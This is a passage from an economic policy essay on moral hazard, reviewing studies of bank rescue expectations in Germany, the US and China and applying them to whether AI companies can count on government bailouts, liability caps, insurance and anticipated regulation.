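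Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers compared.

| Study | Banks | Main comparison | Risk after July 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gropp and colleagues | Savings banks | Before and after, and against banks without the guarantee | Lower |
| Fischer and colleagues | Landesbanken | Against other lenders to German companies, before and after | Higher |
| Körner and Schnabel | Savings banks | Those tied to hard-hit Landesbanken against the rest | Higher where funding costs rose |

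Savings banks may have behaved differently from Landesbanken because the end of the guarantee did less damage to their future profits. They got about 60 percent of their funds from customers' deposits, which deposit insurance still covered. The Landesbanken depended on bond investors, so they faced a larger loss after 2005 and had more to gain from borrowing heavily before then.

The two studies of savings banks can also both be right. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that risk falls by 12 percent at savings banks whose Landesbank had a small downgrade and by 8 percent at those whose Landesbank had a large one. Savings banks as a group then take less risk, as Gropp and colleagues found, but higher funding costs still push risk up, as Körner and Schnabel found. However, in the data of Gropp and colleagues, savings banks in regions with larger downgrades had safer borrowers, which conflicts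 with Körner and Schnabel's finding. This is a weak test because Gropp and colleagues included the downgrades only as a background variable, but some of the disagreement remains.

Fischer and colleagues conclude that governments should not allow long transition periods when they end guarantees. This is good advice for banks like the Landesbanken, but the savings banks had the same four-year transition, and most of the evidence suggests they became more careful. Letting firms borrow on the old terms when they already expect lower profits seems more dangerous than giving them advance notice.

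### Do investors believe that rescues are over?

Germany could end its guarantee by changing the law, but an implicit guarantee isn't written into law, so it ends only when lenders stop expecting a rescue. After the financial crisis of 2008, the US tried to end that expectation with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which created a procedure for winding up large banks at their creditors' expense.

Economists estimate whether lenders believe such a promise by comparing two kinds of price. Shareholders lose heavily when a bank becomes insolvent, so the prices of its shares, and of options to buy or sell them, indicate how likely investors think insolvency is. Bondholders lose money only if the bank becomes insolvent and nobody rescues it. Leaving out some complications, the extra interest they demand is

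extra interest = probability of insolvency × probability of no rescue × share of the loan lost

Suppose a bank has a 2 percent chance of becoming insolvent within a year, and its bondholders would then lose half their money without a rescue. If they see a 5 percent chance of no rescue, they demand 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.05 percentage points of extra interest. If their estimate rises to 13 percent, they demand 0.13 points, which is 2.6 times as much, even though a rescue is still very likely.

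*The Decline of Too Big to Fail* (Berndt, Duffie and Zhu, 2025) uses a much fuller model of six large US banks and finds a shift of about this size. Before the crisis, market prices implied only a 5 percent chance that the government would not rescue one of these banks if it became insolvent, according to the American Economic Association's *Still too big to fail* (2025). The figure rose to around 10 percent after the crisis and later reached 20 percent, so the chance of a rescue was still about 87 percent on average. Yet for a given risk of insolvency, the cost of the banks' wholesale debt, which they raise from professional investors, rose by roughly 170 percent, which shows that lenders can charge much more for risk while still expecting a rescue.

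Falasconi (2026), in *Bailout Expectations, Default Risk and the Dynamics of Bank Credit Spreads*, estimates how much changing expectations of a rescue affected banks' behaviour. In the model, the chance of a rescue falls from about 94 percent before 2008 to 75 percent after Dodd-Frank, then recovers to about 85 percent. Large banks' leverage, the share of their business funded with debt, fell by about 3 percentage points after 2010. Falasconi attributes 1.5 points of this fall to lower expectations of a rescue and 1.2 points to tighter regulation.

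To separate these causes, Falasconi looked at whether borrowing costs and the risk of default moved together. When a bank's loans go bad, both rise. When lenders stop expecting a rescue, borrowing costs rise, but the bank then borrows less and its risk of default falls. Stricter capital rules also reduce the risk of default, but they should lower borrowing costs. After 2010, borrowing costs stayed well above their pre-crisis level, while the risk of default returned to normal. The model attributes 0.28 points of a 0.34-point rise in borrowing costs to lower expectations of a rescue. However, because it assumes that banks borrow more when they expect a rescue, it can estimate the size of this moral hazard but can't test whether it exists.

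Other evidence suggests that the reforms partly backfired. *What can volatility smiles tell us about the too big to fail problem* finds that, after the crisis, option prices implied a growing risk of extreme losses at US banks, except those that Dodd-Frank designated as systemically important. The paper attributes this to the designation itself, which gave investors a list of the banks that the government considered too big to fail. Both this finding and the estimates of Berndt and colleagues could be right if investors came to expect less generous rescues for bondholders but still thought that the state would keep the listed banks going.

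Prices show only whether investors believe a government's promise to impose losses, and the government may still break it. EDHEC's *Still Too Big to Fail*, a 2020 note on research by Berndt, Duffie and Zhu, warned that nobody yet knew whether governments would have the resolve to impose losses the next time an important bank nearly failed.

### The American bank failures of 2023

A partial test came in March 2023. Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March after its depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and Signature Bank failed the same weekend. Neither was among the giant banks usually considered too big to fail. US deposit insurance normally stops at $250,000, but the authorities protected every depositor at both banks. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, also opened an emergency programme that let other banks borrow for up to a year against government bonds. The Fed accepted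 the bonds at face value, even though rising interest rates had pushed their market price well below it.

The programme helped to calm the panic. *Calming the Panic* (2025), a post on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, reports that the programme's announcement made investors consider banks substantially less risky. Loans from the discount window, the Fed's permanent lending facility, had no such effect. In *The Federal Reserve's Response to the 2023 Banking Turmoil*, Arseneau, Klee and colleagues (2025) also judge that the programme worked as a backstop.

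But the emergency programme seems to have left some banks less prepared for the next crisis. After the failures, regulators urged banks to find more varied sources of funding and to practise borrowing from the discount window. A Fed official told banks they would be "very unwise" to count on another tailored solution. In *Emergency Lending and Moral Hazard*, Kandrac and Schlusche (2025) tested whether banks with more access to the programme followed this advice less.

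Banks that were losing deposits were more likely to sign up for the new programme, so a direct comparison between banks that signed up and banks that did not would not have worked. Kandrac and Schlusche instead compared banks by the assets they had left with the Fed before the crisis as security for possible loans from the discount window. Some had left government bonds, which they could move to the new programme with a phone call. Others had left assets that did not qualify, so they had more to do before they could borrow. Which assets a bank had left was unrelated to its gains or losses of deposits before and after the crisis, which makes it a reasonable substitute for assigning access at random.

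Among about 1,400 banks, each extra percentage point of access to the programme, as a share of the bank's liabilities, reduced the growth of its fixed-term deposits in 2023 by about half a percentage point. It also made the bank 2.9 percentage points less likely to practise borrowing from the discount window, Kandrac and Schlusche reported in a conference presentation. The second estimate was smaller and less certain among banks that had placed assets with the programme.

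The results for 2023 don't necessarily show recklessness, because a bank with a cheap credit line has less need for expensive deposits. But the differences in funding persisted at the end of 2024, when hardly any of the emergency loans remained. This suggests that some banks expected similar help in the future, although Kandrac and Schlusche did not observe such expectations directly. Official warnings apparently did little to change them, much as Dam and Koetter had found in Germany.

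### China lets one bank's creditors lose money

American officials protected all depositors because they feared that losses at one bank would frighten lenders away from others. Something like this happened in China four years earlier. According to *Let a Small Bank Fail* (Liu, Wang and Zhou, 2024), the Chinese authorities had repaid every creditor of a failing bank in full for two decades. On 24 May 2019, after taking over Baoshang, a troubled city bank, they announced that they would fully repay only creditors with claims below 50 million yuan and that the rest should expect some losses.

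Lenders immediately lost confidence in other small banks. The Bank of Jinzhou raised 5.8 billion yuan in the 15 days before the announcement by selling certificates of deposit, a kind of short-term debt, to other financial institutions, but only 0.2 billion in the 15 days after. On 10 June the authorities gave its new certificates a temporary guarantee. Five other small banks also ran into severe trouble and needed government help. Across the market, borrowing became more expensive for small banks but not for the largest ones, which lenders still expected the state to save.

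Liu and colleagues argue that lenders had changed their minds about rescues rather than about the banks' finances. A general shortage of cash is an unlikely cause, because the authorities had put large amounts of money into the market. The pattern remained when they excluded banks similar to Baoshang, which lenders might have suspected of having the same hidden problems. It was also stronger in provinces whose governments were less able to afford a rescue. Before the announcement, a small bank's borrowing costs were not clearly related to its profits or bad loans, but afterwards weaker banks paid more.

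Liu and colleagues conclude that the change also discouraged small banks from taking excessive risks. This is plausible because risk had become more expensive for the banks, but the paper's strongest evidence is about the price of borrowing rather than what the banks did with the money.

The episode also illustrates the commitment problem, because the Chinese authorities imposed losses at one bank and then supported six others, whose creditors lost nothing. Liu and colleagues think the first decision still had the more lasting effect on expectations, because it broke with 20 years of practice. They add that rescuing a small bank in full can cost less than dealing with the failures that might follow, which would justify the American decision in 2023.

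### What carries over to other industries

Large companies outside banking might also expect a rescue, but they differ from banks in ways that affect how likely they are to expect one and how much harm that does. One difference is that banks get much of their money from insured depositors, who have no reason to care how a bank is run, even if nobody expects a special rescue. Most other companies borrow from people who can lose money, so an expected rescue makes borrowing cheaper only if those lenders believe it will happen. In US bond prices from 1990 to 2012, Acharya, Anginer and Warburton (2016), in *The End of Market Discipline*, found that lenders charged most financial firms for risk but not the very largest ones. Size made no such difference in other industries, which suggests that being large was not enough to convince lenders that the state would save a company.

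Banks can also fail unusually fast, because depositors can withdraw their money within days. Officials may have a single weekend to decide whether to rescue a bank, and they have to worry about which bank will fail next. A company with long-term debts usually has months to negotiate with its lenders, and it can often keep operating in bankruptcy. That makes refusing a rescue less harmful, so lenders can more easily believe that the government will refuse. The difference is smaller if the company relies on short-term loans or shares its lenders with its rivals.

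In other respects, banks are under tighter control than AI companies. Capital rules limit how much banks can borrow, and supervisors can fine them or block their choice of managers. The German and American estimates therefore measure how much risk banks take despite these limits. AI companies face no such limits, so they could respond more strongly if their lenders expected a rescue.

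## Whether AI companies can count on a government rescue

Banks tend to take more financial risk when they expect a rescue, but AI companies will do the same only if they or their lenders expect one. They might expect two kinds of help. A financial backstop would repay a company's lenders, or keep the company running, after it ran out of money. A backstop for harm would cover damage the company's models did to other people if the company could not pay for it. People often conflate the two in public debate, partly because of a widely quoted answer by Sam Altman.

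### The "backstop" remark

Altman gave that answer on 17 October 2025, in a live interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, published as *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025). Cowen said that the US government insures nuclear power plants and asked whether it would end up insuring AI companies too. Altman replied that once something is big enough, the federal government is "kind of the insurer of last resort", as in past financial crises, and that he expected this to apply to AI. He also said he did not want the government to write OpenAI's insurance policies. Cowen had asked about accidents, but Altman answered mostly about financial crises. His answer suggests that he thought federal help was likely in a large enough crisis, but it does not suggest that OpenAI was borrowing more because of it.

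Ten days later OpenAI asked the White House for help with building costs. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) quotes the request in a letter to Altman. OpenAI wanted Congress to extend a 35 percent tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centres. It also suggested grants, loans and loan guarantees for American manufacturers, including makers of power grid equipment.

On 5 November OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, went further, saying in a public interview that the government could provide "the backstop, the guarantee" that would allow companies to finance data-centre chips. When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she answered, "Exactly." If such a guarantee lowered the interest rate on a $100 billion loan from 9 to 5 percent, for example, the borrower would save $4 billion a year.

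Friar quickly took the remark back, saying OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop for its infrastructure commitments. On 6 November David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout. He wrote that the US had at least five major frontier companies and that others would replace any that failed (Bort, 2025, *Sam Altman says he doesn't want the government to bail out OpenAI*).

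Altman posted his own denial a few hours later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman distances OpenAI from data center bailout talk* (2025). He wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and added, "If we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail." But he saw a case for governments to build and own computing power for their own benefit, and he still supported loan guarantees for US chip factories. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's Sam Altman is not looking for government rescue* quotes the post at length.

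Warren pointed out that this denial covers OpenAI's own data centres but not support for the whole industry, from which OpenAI would also benefit. Her reading is fair, but companies in many industries ask for subsidies, and asking for cheaper loans does not show that a company expects the state to save it from bankruptcy.

Sacks's position also became less clear. Eighteen days after ruling out a bailout, he wrote that AI investment accounted for half of US economic growth and that a reversal would risk a recession, adding, "We can't afford to go backwards." The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *A tale of two AI capitalisms*, thought Sacks was preparing the ground for a bailout. *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a 2026 report from the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against corporate concentration, makes a similar argument. But Sacks's post did not mention a rescue, and he could have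 used the same words to argue for lighter regulation.

### How much the companies have promised to spend

The likelihood of a rescue matters more because the sums are so large. When Warren wrote to Altman in January 2026, OpenAI had committed to spending about $1.4 trillion over eight years, while its revenue was about $20 billion a year. Warren used the company's own forecasts of $100 billion in revenue in 2028 and $200 billion by 2030, and generously assumed that it would reach the higher figure a year early. That gives 100 + 5 × 200 = $1,100 billion from 2028 through 2033, $300 billion less than the commitments. This total leaves out about $90 billion that OpenAI expected to earn in 2026 and 2027. It also assumes that the company could spend all its revenue on these contracts, although it has staff and other costs to pay.

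Anthropic disclosed its compute commitments in autumn 2026, in its filings to sell shares to the public. They totaled $895.4 billion in early November, and an amendment on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). West (2026) gave figures for the largest technology companies in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee in June.

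| Company | Amount | Period | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About $1.4 trillion | Eight years | Commitments as of January 2026 |
| Anthropic | $900.9 billion | Up to 2045 | Purchases and leases, mostly for computing |
| Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together | About $700 billion | 2026 only | Planned investment |

The four companies in the last row earn large profits from other businesses, but those profits no longer cover the cost. West cites a forecast by Morgan Stanley analysts that big technology companies will spend nearly $3 trillion through 2028 and generate only about half of that in cash.

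About $71 billion of Anthropic's commitments falls due in the year from October 2026, and about $452 billion in total by the end of 2030, so its bills will rise to well over $100 billion a year from late 2027. The company has some room to cut back, because $213.8 billion, or nearly a quarter of the commitments in the first version of the figures, depended on conditions or came with a right to terminate, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). A company that was sure of a rescue would have less reason to negotiate such terms, although Anthropic's suppliers may have wanted some of them too.

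Commitments on this scale could be a sign of moral hazard, but a company that simply expected huge demand would make them too, so we can't tell from their size which explanation is right. Altman gave the second explanation in his November post, writing that OpenAI was more likely to have too little computing power than too much.

### The government as a shareholder

In 2026 the discussion moved from loans to ownership. In June President Trump spoke of making the public partners in the AI revolution (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). The government had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a 50% public stake in AI companies. Neither Trump's idea nor Sanders's had a legal mechanism, according to *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026).

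OpenAI reportedly offered the government 5 percent of the company in July. In an interview published on 1 October, Trump ruled out nationalising the frontier companies but said he "might" take shares in them. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) also reports that Anthropic and the administration denied having discussed a stake in Anthropic.

Lenders could reasonably take a government stake in an AI company as a sign that a rescue had become more likely, because officials would have something to lose if the company failed. At OpenAI's June valuation of $850 billion, a 5 percent stake would be worth $42.5 billion, and a president who had boasted about the profit on it would find it awkward to let the company fail. The stake would not itself be a rescue, though. If the company gave the government the shares for nothing, it would receive no cash and its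 lenders would be no safer.

Some Democrats tried to send lenders the opposite message. On 20 November, the Revolving Door Project, which monitors corporate influence on government, urged the party to rule out public money for the industry under any circumstances (*RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout*, 2026). Three days later, Senator Adam Schiff called on Congress to make the same promise (*No AI company is too big to fail*, 2026). He wrote that investors "may be" gambling on a bailout like the one in 2008.

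### Would a government really refuse?

The case for expecting a rescue is that a large AI company's failure would do damage throughout the economy, no rival could quickly take its place, and the state considers AI essential to national power. Officials would therefore rescue the company in a crisis, even if they had promised not to.

There is some evidence that a failure would spread. OpenAI has little debt of its own, but Warren cites reporting that its partners borrowed almost $100 billion to build data centres for it, so its failure would endanger companies such as Oracle and CoreWeave, which rent out computing power. A failure could also spread through share prices. According to the Open Markets Institute, eight American technology companies made up 36 percent of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, in March 2026. The eight largest had made up 15 percent at the peak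 of the internet boom in 2000. The Revolving Door Project (2026) reports that the credit rating agency Fitch listed a fall in AI markets among the main short-term risks to finance in the third quarter of 2026.

The Open Markets Institute replies that the damage from a collapse of technology companies would spread less than the damage from a collapse of banks. A fall in share prices makes people poorer, but it doesn't force other companies to close within days. The Nasdaq, an index dominated by technology shares, lost more than three quarters of its value between 2000 and 2002, and the government let internet companies fail.

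Today's boom relies more on debt, however. Schiff notes that banks, insurers and pension funds are lending to fund it, often through arrangements that hide who would bear the losses. If an AI company couldn't repay, the government might rescue these lenders and let the company fail. The prospect of such a rescue would still encourage financial risk, because lenders who expect to be protected have less reason to charge AI companies more interest to cover the risk.

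Sacks replied that other frontier companies would replace one that failed. This is convincing for a single failure, because the data centres would still exist and customers could switch to another model. Marcus thought that Google could readily step in for OpenAI. The argument is less convincing if several companies fail together because demand for AI falls short of what they all expected.

The Open Markets Institute also denies that AI is strategically important. That is hard to reconcile with the government's decisions in June 2026 to order classified tests of new models and use export controls against two of them. A better reply is that a government can keep a useful company running without protecting the people who financed it. In 2009 the US Treasury put about $50 billion into General Motors and took it through bankruptcy. The old shareholders lost almost everything, and bondholders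 took heavy losses. A rescue on these terms gives owners and lenders much less reason to gamble.

Finally, Congress can't reliably commit to refusing a rescue. A later Congress can reverse the decision, and even the same Congress can give way within days. On 29 September 2008 the House of Representatives voted down a $700 billion rescue of the financial system. Share prices plunged, and four days later the House passed an amended version.

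Public pledges like Schiff's may help, because they make it more embarrassing to grant a bailout later. The 2008 bailouts were unpopular with voters of both parties, and many communities oppose new data centres. But politicians can keep a pledge against bailouts and still help in less visible ways. The Open Markets Institute, following the legal scholar Cheryl Block, distinguishes overt bailouts, such as share purchases and loan guarantees, from covert ones, such as relief from taxes or other legal obligations. A generous defence contract could have a similar effect.

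The commitment problem is worst when many companies are in trouble at once. *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (Farhi and Tirole, 2012) models banks that choose how much to rely on short-term debt. The government can help them by cutting interest rates, but this helps every bank, including those that don't need it, and harms the rest of the economy, so it is worth doing only if enough banks are in trouble. Each bank therefore has more reason to take a risk if the others are taking it too.

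The same could apply to AI companies. Suppose that a broad rescue would cost the public $100 billion, however many companies needed it, and that each failure would cost the economy $40 billion. If one company failed, the government would not step in, because the rescue would cost more than the failure. If four failed together, spending $100 billion on a rescue would prevent $160 billion in losses. A company that borrowed recklessly could therefore expect help only if its rivals had made the same bet. Several frontier companies are now betting that demand will justify enormous data centres, and Schiff warns that the industry is borrowing from an increasingly small group of lenders.

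The government seems unlikely to rescue a single failed company in a way that spares its owners. Support for lenders after an industry-wide crash is much more plausible, and neither Sacks's reply nor Schiff's pledge would do much to rule it out.

### What would show that lenders expect a rescue

Lenders' expectations matter more than politicians' promises because they determine how cheaply AI companies can borrow today. If lenders were counting on a rescue, an AI company would pay less interest than an equally risky company that the state had no reason to save. Borrowing costs for OpenAI's partners should also have fallen after Friar's remark and risen after Sacks's denial, after adjusting for other events. For many banks, rating agencies publish one credit rating that includes expected government support and another that leaves it out. If they did the same for an AI company, a higher rating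 with support included would be fairly direct evidence that they expected a rescue.

Schiff and Warren warn of moral hazard, but neither cites a bond price, a rating or a lender's statement to show that lenders expect a rescue. Schiff says only that investors may be assuming one. Warren had earlier suggested, in a November 2025 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, that OpenAI might be deliberately entangling itself with the government and the economy. Evidence of what lenders expect is hard to collect because much of the debt belongs to OpenAI's partners or sits in private loans whose prices nobody publishes.

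Friar's remark may itself be evidence against a strong implicit guarantee. In November 2025, Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said that a federal backstop could "really drop the cost" of financing. A formal guarantee would have made little difference if lenders had already been confident that the government would repay them. She evidently thought it would make a large difference, so lenders were probably still charging for the risk of losing money then. This fits the finding by Acharya and colleagues that large companies outside finance did not borrow as if the government would repay their debts. Lenders may have changed their minds since the talk of government stakes began.

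### Damage that a company cannot pay for

A developer can avoid paying for some of the harm it causes without any government decision. If it is judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay all the damages it owes, the victims bear the rest unless taxpayers choose to compensate them. A company can foresee this without guessing what politicians will do.

Anthropic warns investors in its IPO filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The company also says that a catastrophic incident could cause losses beyond what insurers have the capacity or expertise to cover (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*).

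Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, even though this was an ordinary legal claim. The company has also promised to cover some of its business partners' legal losses, with no upper limit. These promises increase its financial risk, but they also give it a reason to avoid the harms they cover.

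The nuclear industry, which Cowen had in mind, faced a similar problem in the 1950s. Private insurers would together cover only about $60 million per reactor, and companies were unwilling to build reactors without more protection. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, under which the government promised up to $500 million on top of the private insurance. The Act also capped the industry's liability at the combined $560 million.

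Later amendments replaced most of this public support with the industry's own money. Each large nuclear plant now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all large reactors contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, for a total of around $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress has undertaken to decide how to compensate the remaining victims. Cowen's description of the government as the insurer fits the 1957 law better than today's, which would use public money only after an extreme accident.

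A liability cap makes a company less careful only if the cap is lower than what the company could pay. Suppose an AI company is worth $200 billion and its model causes $500 billion in damage. A cap of $16 billion would save the owners $184 billion. A cap of $300 billion would save them nothing, because the company would be bankrupt before it reached the cap.

Even with the cap, nuclear operators have strong reasons to be careful. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million for claims by the public and legal costs, and the reactor cleanup cost about $1 billion. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can also refuse a licence or shut down a plant. By contrast, an AI model might still work after criminals had used it to harm thousands of people, and no US law yet requires a comparable licence. A similar cap could therefore weaken safety more in AI than it has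 in nuclear power.

Insurance could give AI companies a reason to prevent damage that they couldn't pay for themselves. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a December 2025 article by Cristian Trout, accepts that insurance creates moral hazard. But insurers can counteract this by inspecting companies, charging riskier ones more, leaving part of the loss with them or refusing to cover them. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm overall only when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard.

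Suppose a company worth $200 billion has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $500 billion of damage. Extra testing would cost $2 billion a year and halve that chance.

| Insurance | What the company saves by testing, per year | Does testing pay? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.005 × 200 = $1 billion | No |
| Full cover, same premium whatever the company does | Nothing | No |
| Full cover, premium equal to the expected damage | 0.005 × 500 = $2.5 billion | Yes |

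Without insurance, the company ignores the $300 billion of damage that it couldn't pay for. An insurer that charges for the whole risk makes the company take that damage into account before anything goes wrong. But an insurer that can't tell a careful company from a careless one removes even the weak incentive to be careful that the company had without insurance.

A $500 billion insurance policy is not realistic today. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes a young market in which some established insurers are starting to exclude AI risks from their policies, leaving gaps for others to fill. The 2025 article therefore proposes that the law require a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a specialised insurer they own jointly. The law would bar them from relying on an insurer owned by a single developer, because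 that developer would still bear the risk. Trout now works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research.

The article also warns of "charity hazard", which arises when the prospect of a government bailout or subsidy limits what a company can lose. If developers expect the government to pay for the harm from a catastrophe, they have less reason to buy insurance, and without it no insurer will check how careful they are.

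### When a financial rescue would affect safety

A company that expects a financial rescue may take more financial risk without becoming less careful about harming people. If the government would repay the company's lenders after a fall in demand for AI, the company has a reason to borrow more and build more data centres. But it would still face the same lawsuits, fines and loss of customers after an accident, so it has no new reason to skip safety tests.

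Expecting such a rescue could even make a company's products safer, because a company short of cash is tempted to release early. Trout's article lists financial distress among the pressures that distort how much care companies take. Anthropic says in its filing that additional safety testing could affect its competitive position. A company that knew it would survive a bad year could test for longer.

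Expecting a rescue would increase safety risk if the company thought one would also come after an accident it had caused. Officials might consider a company too important for defence to let it close, even after its model had caused a disaster, and might lend it the money to pay its victims. If the owners expected to keep their shares, they would have much less to lose from releasing a dangerous model. Cheap loans could also increase safety risk by paying for larger training runs that produce dangerous capabilities before anyone knows how to control them.

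Government stakes could have a similar effect by making penalties less credible. In the interview where he considered buying into OpenAI and Anthropic, Trump threatened AI companies with unacceptable penalties if their agents broke into government websites, though he added that he did not have to destroy the industry. A government that owned 5 percent of a company would lose $50 million for every $1 billion a penalty took off its value. That is trivial for the US Treasury, but a forced shutdown could wipe out a holding worth tens of billions of dollars. Executives might reasonably doubt that officials would order one.

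## When expected rules and liability make firms more careful

An expected fine, lawsuit or restriction makes a company more careful today only if its executives believe that the rule will take effect and will cover what the company is doing now. They must also believe that inspectors or courts will discover violations and that the company will actually bear the penalty.

For a fine, these beliefs multiply:

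expected cost = chance the rule comes × chance it covers the conduct × chance of detection × amount paid

Suppose executives see a two-in-three chance that a law will pass, a three-in-four chance that it will cover the model they are about to release, and a one-in-five chance that regulators will notice a violation. A fine of $1.5 billion then has an expected cost of 0.67 × 0.75 × 0.2 × $1.5 billion, or about $150 million. If skipping some safety tests saves the company $200 million, it has a financial reason to skip them, even though the fine would be much larger than the savings.

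Future rules often don't cover products already on the market. A future licence for new models would not apply to a model that customers already use, and legislators may exempt existing products altogether. Under older laws, however, a court can hold a company responsible for harm from a model it has already released, and the Federal Trade Commission can investigate past business practices without waiting for Congress. A future rule can still affect today's choices if those choices will still matter when it takes effect, for example because changing a model later would cost more than building it differently now.

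Outsiders can test a public model, but they can't see how a company uses an unreleased one internally or which staff warnings it ignored. California's whistleblower protections and the EU AI Office's power to demand documents both raise the chance that violations are discovered. In the formula, doubling that chance deters as much as doubling the fine, and it works even when the company couldn't afford a larger fine.

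### When the company cannot pay

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that a firm has no reason to consider liability beyond what it owns. A firm with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because it loses everything either way. The firm may therefore start an activity that is too dangerous to be worthwhile, and may then take too little care in carrying it out. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in damage, and then spends too little on safety.

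The problem grows with the size of the harm. Suppose an AI company is worth $20 billion, and a safety programme would cut the yearly chance of an accident from 3 percent to 1 percent. The table shows how much the company could justify spending on the programme each year if it had to pay for any harm it caused, up to the full $20 billion.

| Harm from an accident | Share the company could pay | Value of the programme to everyone | Value to the company |
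|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 100% | $0.2 billion | $0.2 billion |
| $20 billion | 100% | $0.4 billion | $0.4 billion |
| $100 billion | 20% | $2 billion | $0.4 billion |
| $1,000 billion | 2% | $20 billion | $0.4 billion |

Liability gives the company the right incentive for damage up to $20 billion. Beyond that, greater damage makes the programme more valuable to the public but not to the company, so liability works worst for the disasters that people worry about most. The largest AI companies are worth far more than $20 billion and can pay for most ordinary accidents. But much of their valuation reflects hopes for future profit, which could vanish after a disaster, just when victims would need compensation.

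The form of liability also matters. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it was less careful than the law requires. Suppose the programme costs $0.5 billion a year and an accident would do $100 billion of damage.

Under strict liability, the company's expected loss without the programme is 0.03 × 20 = $0.6 billion. With the programme, it spends $0.5 billion and still expects to lose 0.01 × 20 = $0.2 billion, or $0.7 billion in total, so it doesn't adopt the programme. Under a negligence rule that requires the programme, a company that adopts it spends $0.5 billion and owes nothing after an accident. That is less than the $0.6 billion it would expect to lose without the programme, so it adopts it.

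Shavell proved in general that a negligence rule makes some firms take proper care even though they could not pay for the harm. But this company would ignore a requirement that cost more than $0.6 billion. The result also assumes that everyone knows what proper care is. Courts have had decades to settle that for drivers and surgeons, but they have hardly begun for companies that train frontier models.

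Insurance could cover the damages a firm cannot pay, but such a firm has little reason to buy it. If the firm with $30,000 insured itself fully against the $100,000 liability, 70% of its premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on other people. This strengthens the case for compulsory insurance, which Trout proposes for the largest AI developers.

Another remedy is to let only firms with enough money operate. Shavell (2005) found that a minimum asset requirement reduces excessive risk-taking but also keeps out some poorer firms whose activity would do more good than harm. In AI, such a requirement would protect the richest developers from new competitors.

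### How firms respond to rules that are still proposals

To study whether firms react to rules that don't yet exist, Chang, Kalmenovitz and Lopez-Lira (2024) traced about 43,000 rules that US federal agencies had proposed since 1995 in *Follow the Pipeline*. Two-thirds became final, after 21 months on average. Agencies withdrew the rest, typically after 41 months. On an average day, 3,500 proposals were pending.

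Chang and colleagues used software that sorts texts into 100 topics to match proposals to the firms they mattered to. The software compared the proposals with what each firm discussed in its conference calls with investors. For example, a drug maker that talks a lot about clinical trials counts as more exposed when agencies are planning many rules on medicine. The researchers then followed firms from 2008 to 2021 to see what changed when their exposure rose.

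For a firm with $10 billion in assets, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure was associated with about $31 million more in production costs, $10 million more in overheads and $10 million less in profit per quarter. These are separate estimates, so they need not add up. Chang and colleagues adjusted for the burden of existing rules, so the figures should reflect the proposed ones.

Firms also seem to judge how likely a proposal is to succeed. Chang and colleagues estimated each proposal's chances from its length, the agency behind it, its starting year and its importance. Proposals with below-average chances had almost no effect on costs or profits, while likelier ones had more than twice the effect found across all proposals. This supports the idea that firms react to what they expect rather than to whatever is in the news. It also suggests that a bill few people expect to pass will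 do little to restrain AI companies, although the study covers agency rules, not bills in Congress.

Expected rules may not explain all of the rise in costs, because agencies don't choose their targets at random. A struggling industry might have rising costs and attract new rules at the same time. Chang and colleagues compared each firm with its own past and with its industry, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The reaction was also much weaker among large firms. In the largest fifth of firms in each industry, production costs did not clearly rise, perhaps because big companies already employ people to deal with regulation. Frontier AI companies may be more like these large firms than like the average firm.

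Higher overheads do not prove greater care either, because a company can spend the money on lawyers or lobbying instead of safety engineers. An earlier version of *Follow the Pipeline*, based on 41,000 proposals, reported that exposed firms lobbied more. The 2024 version found no clear change in whether firms lobbied, and those that did spent about $100,000 a year less when their exposure rose by one standard deviation. Chang and colleagues suggest that lobbying is less worthwhile when a firm faces many proposals at once. The change in findings between versions is a good reason not to rely on either result.

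Firms may have more reason to fight a single important rule. *Anticipatory Effects around Proposed Regulation* (Hendricks, Neilson and colleagues, 2023) studied how banks responded to Basel III, the international capital rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Before the rules were final, the affected banks lobbied against them and changed their financial reporting, then altered their business to reduce their exposure.

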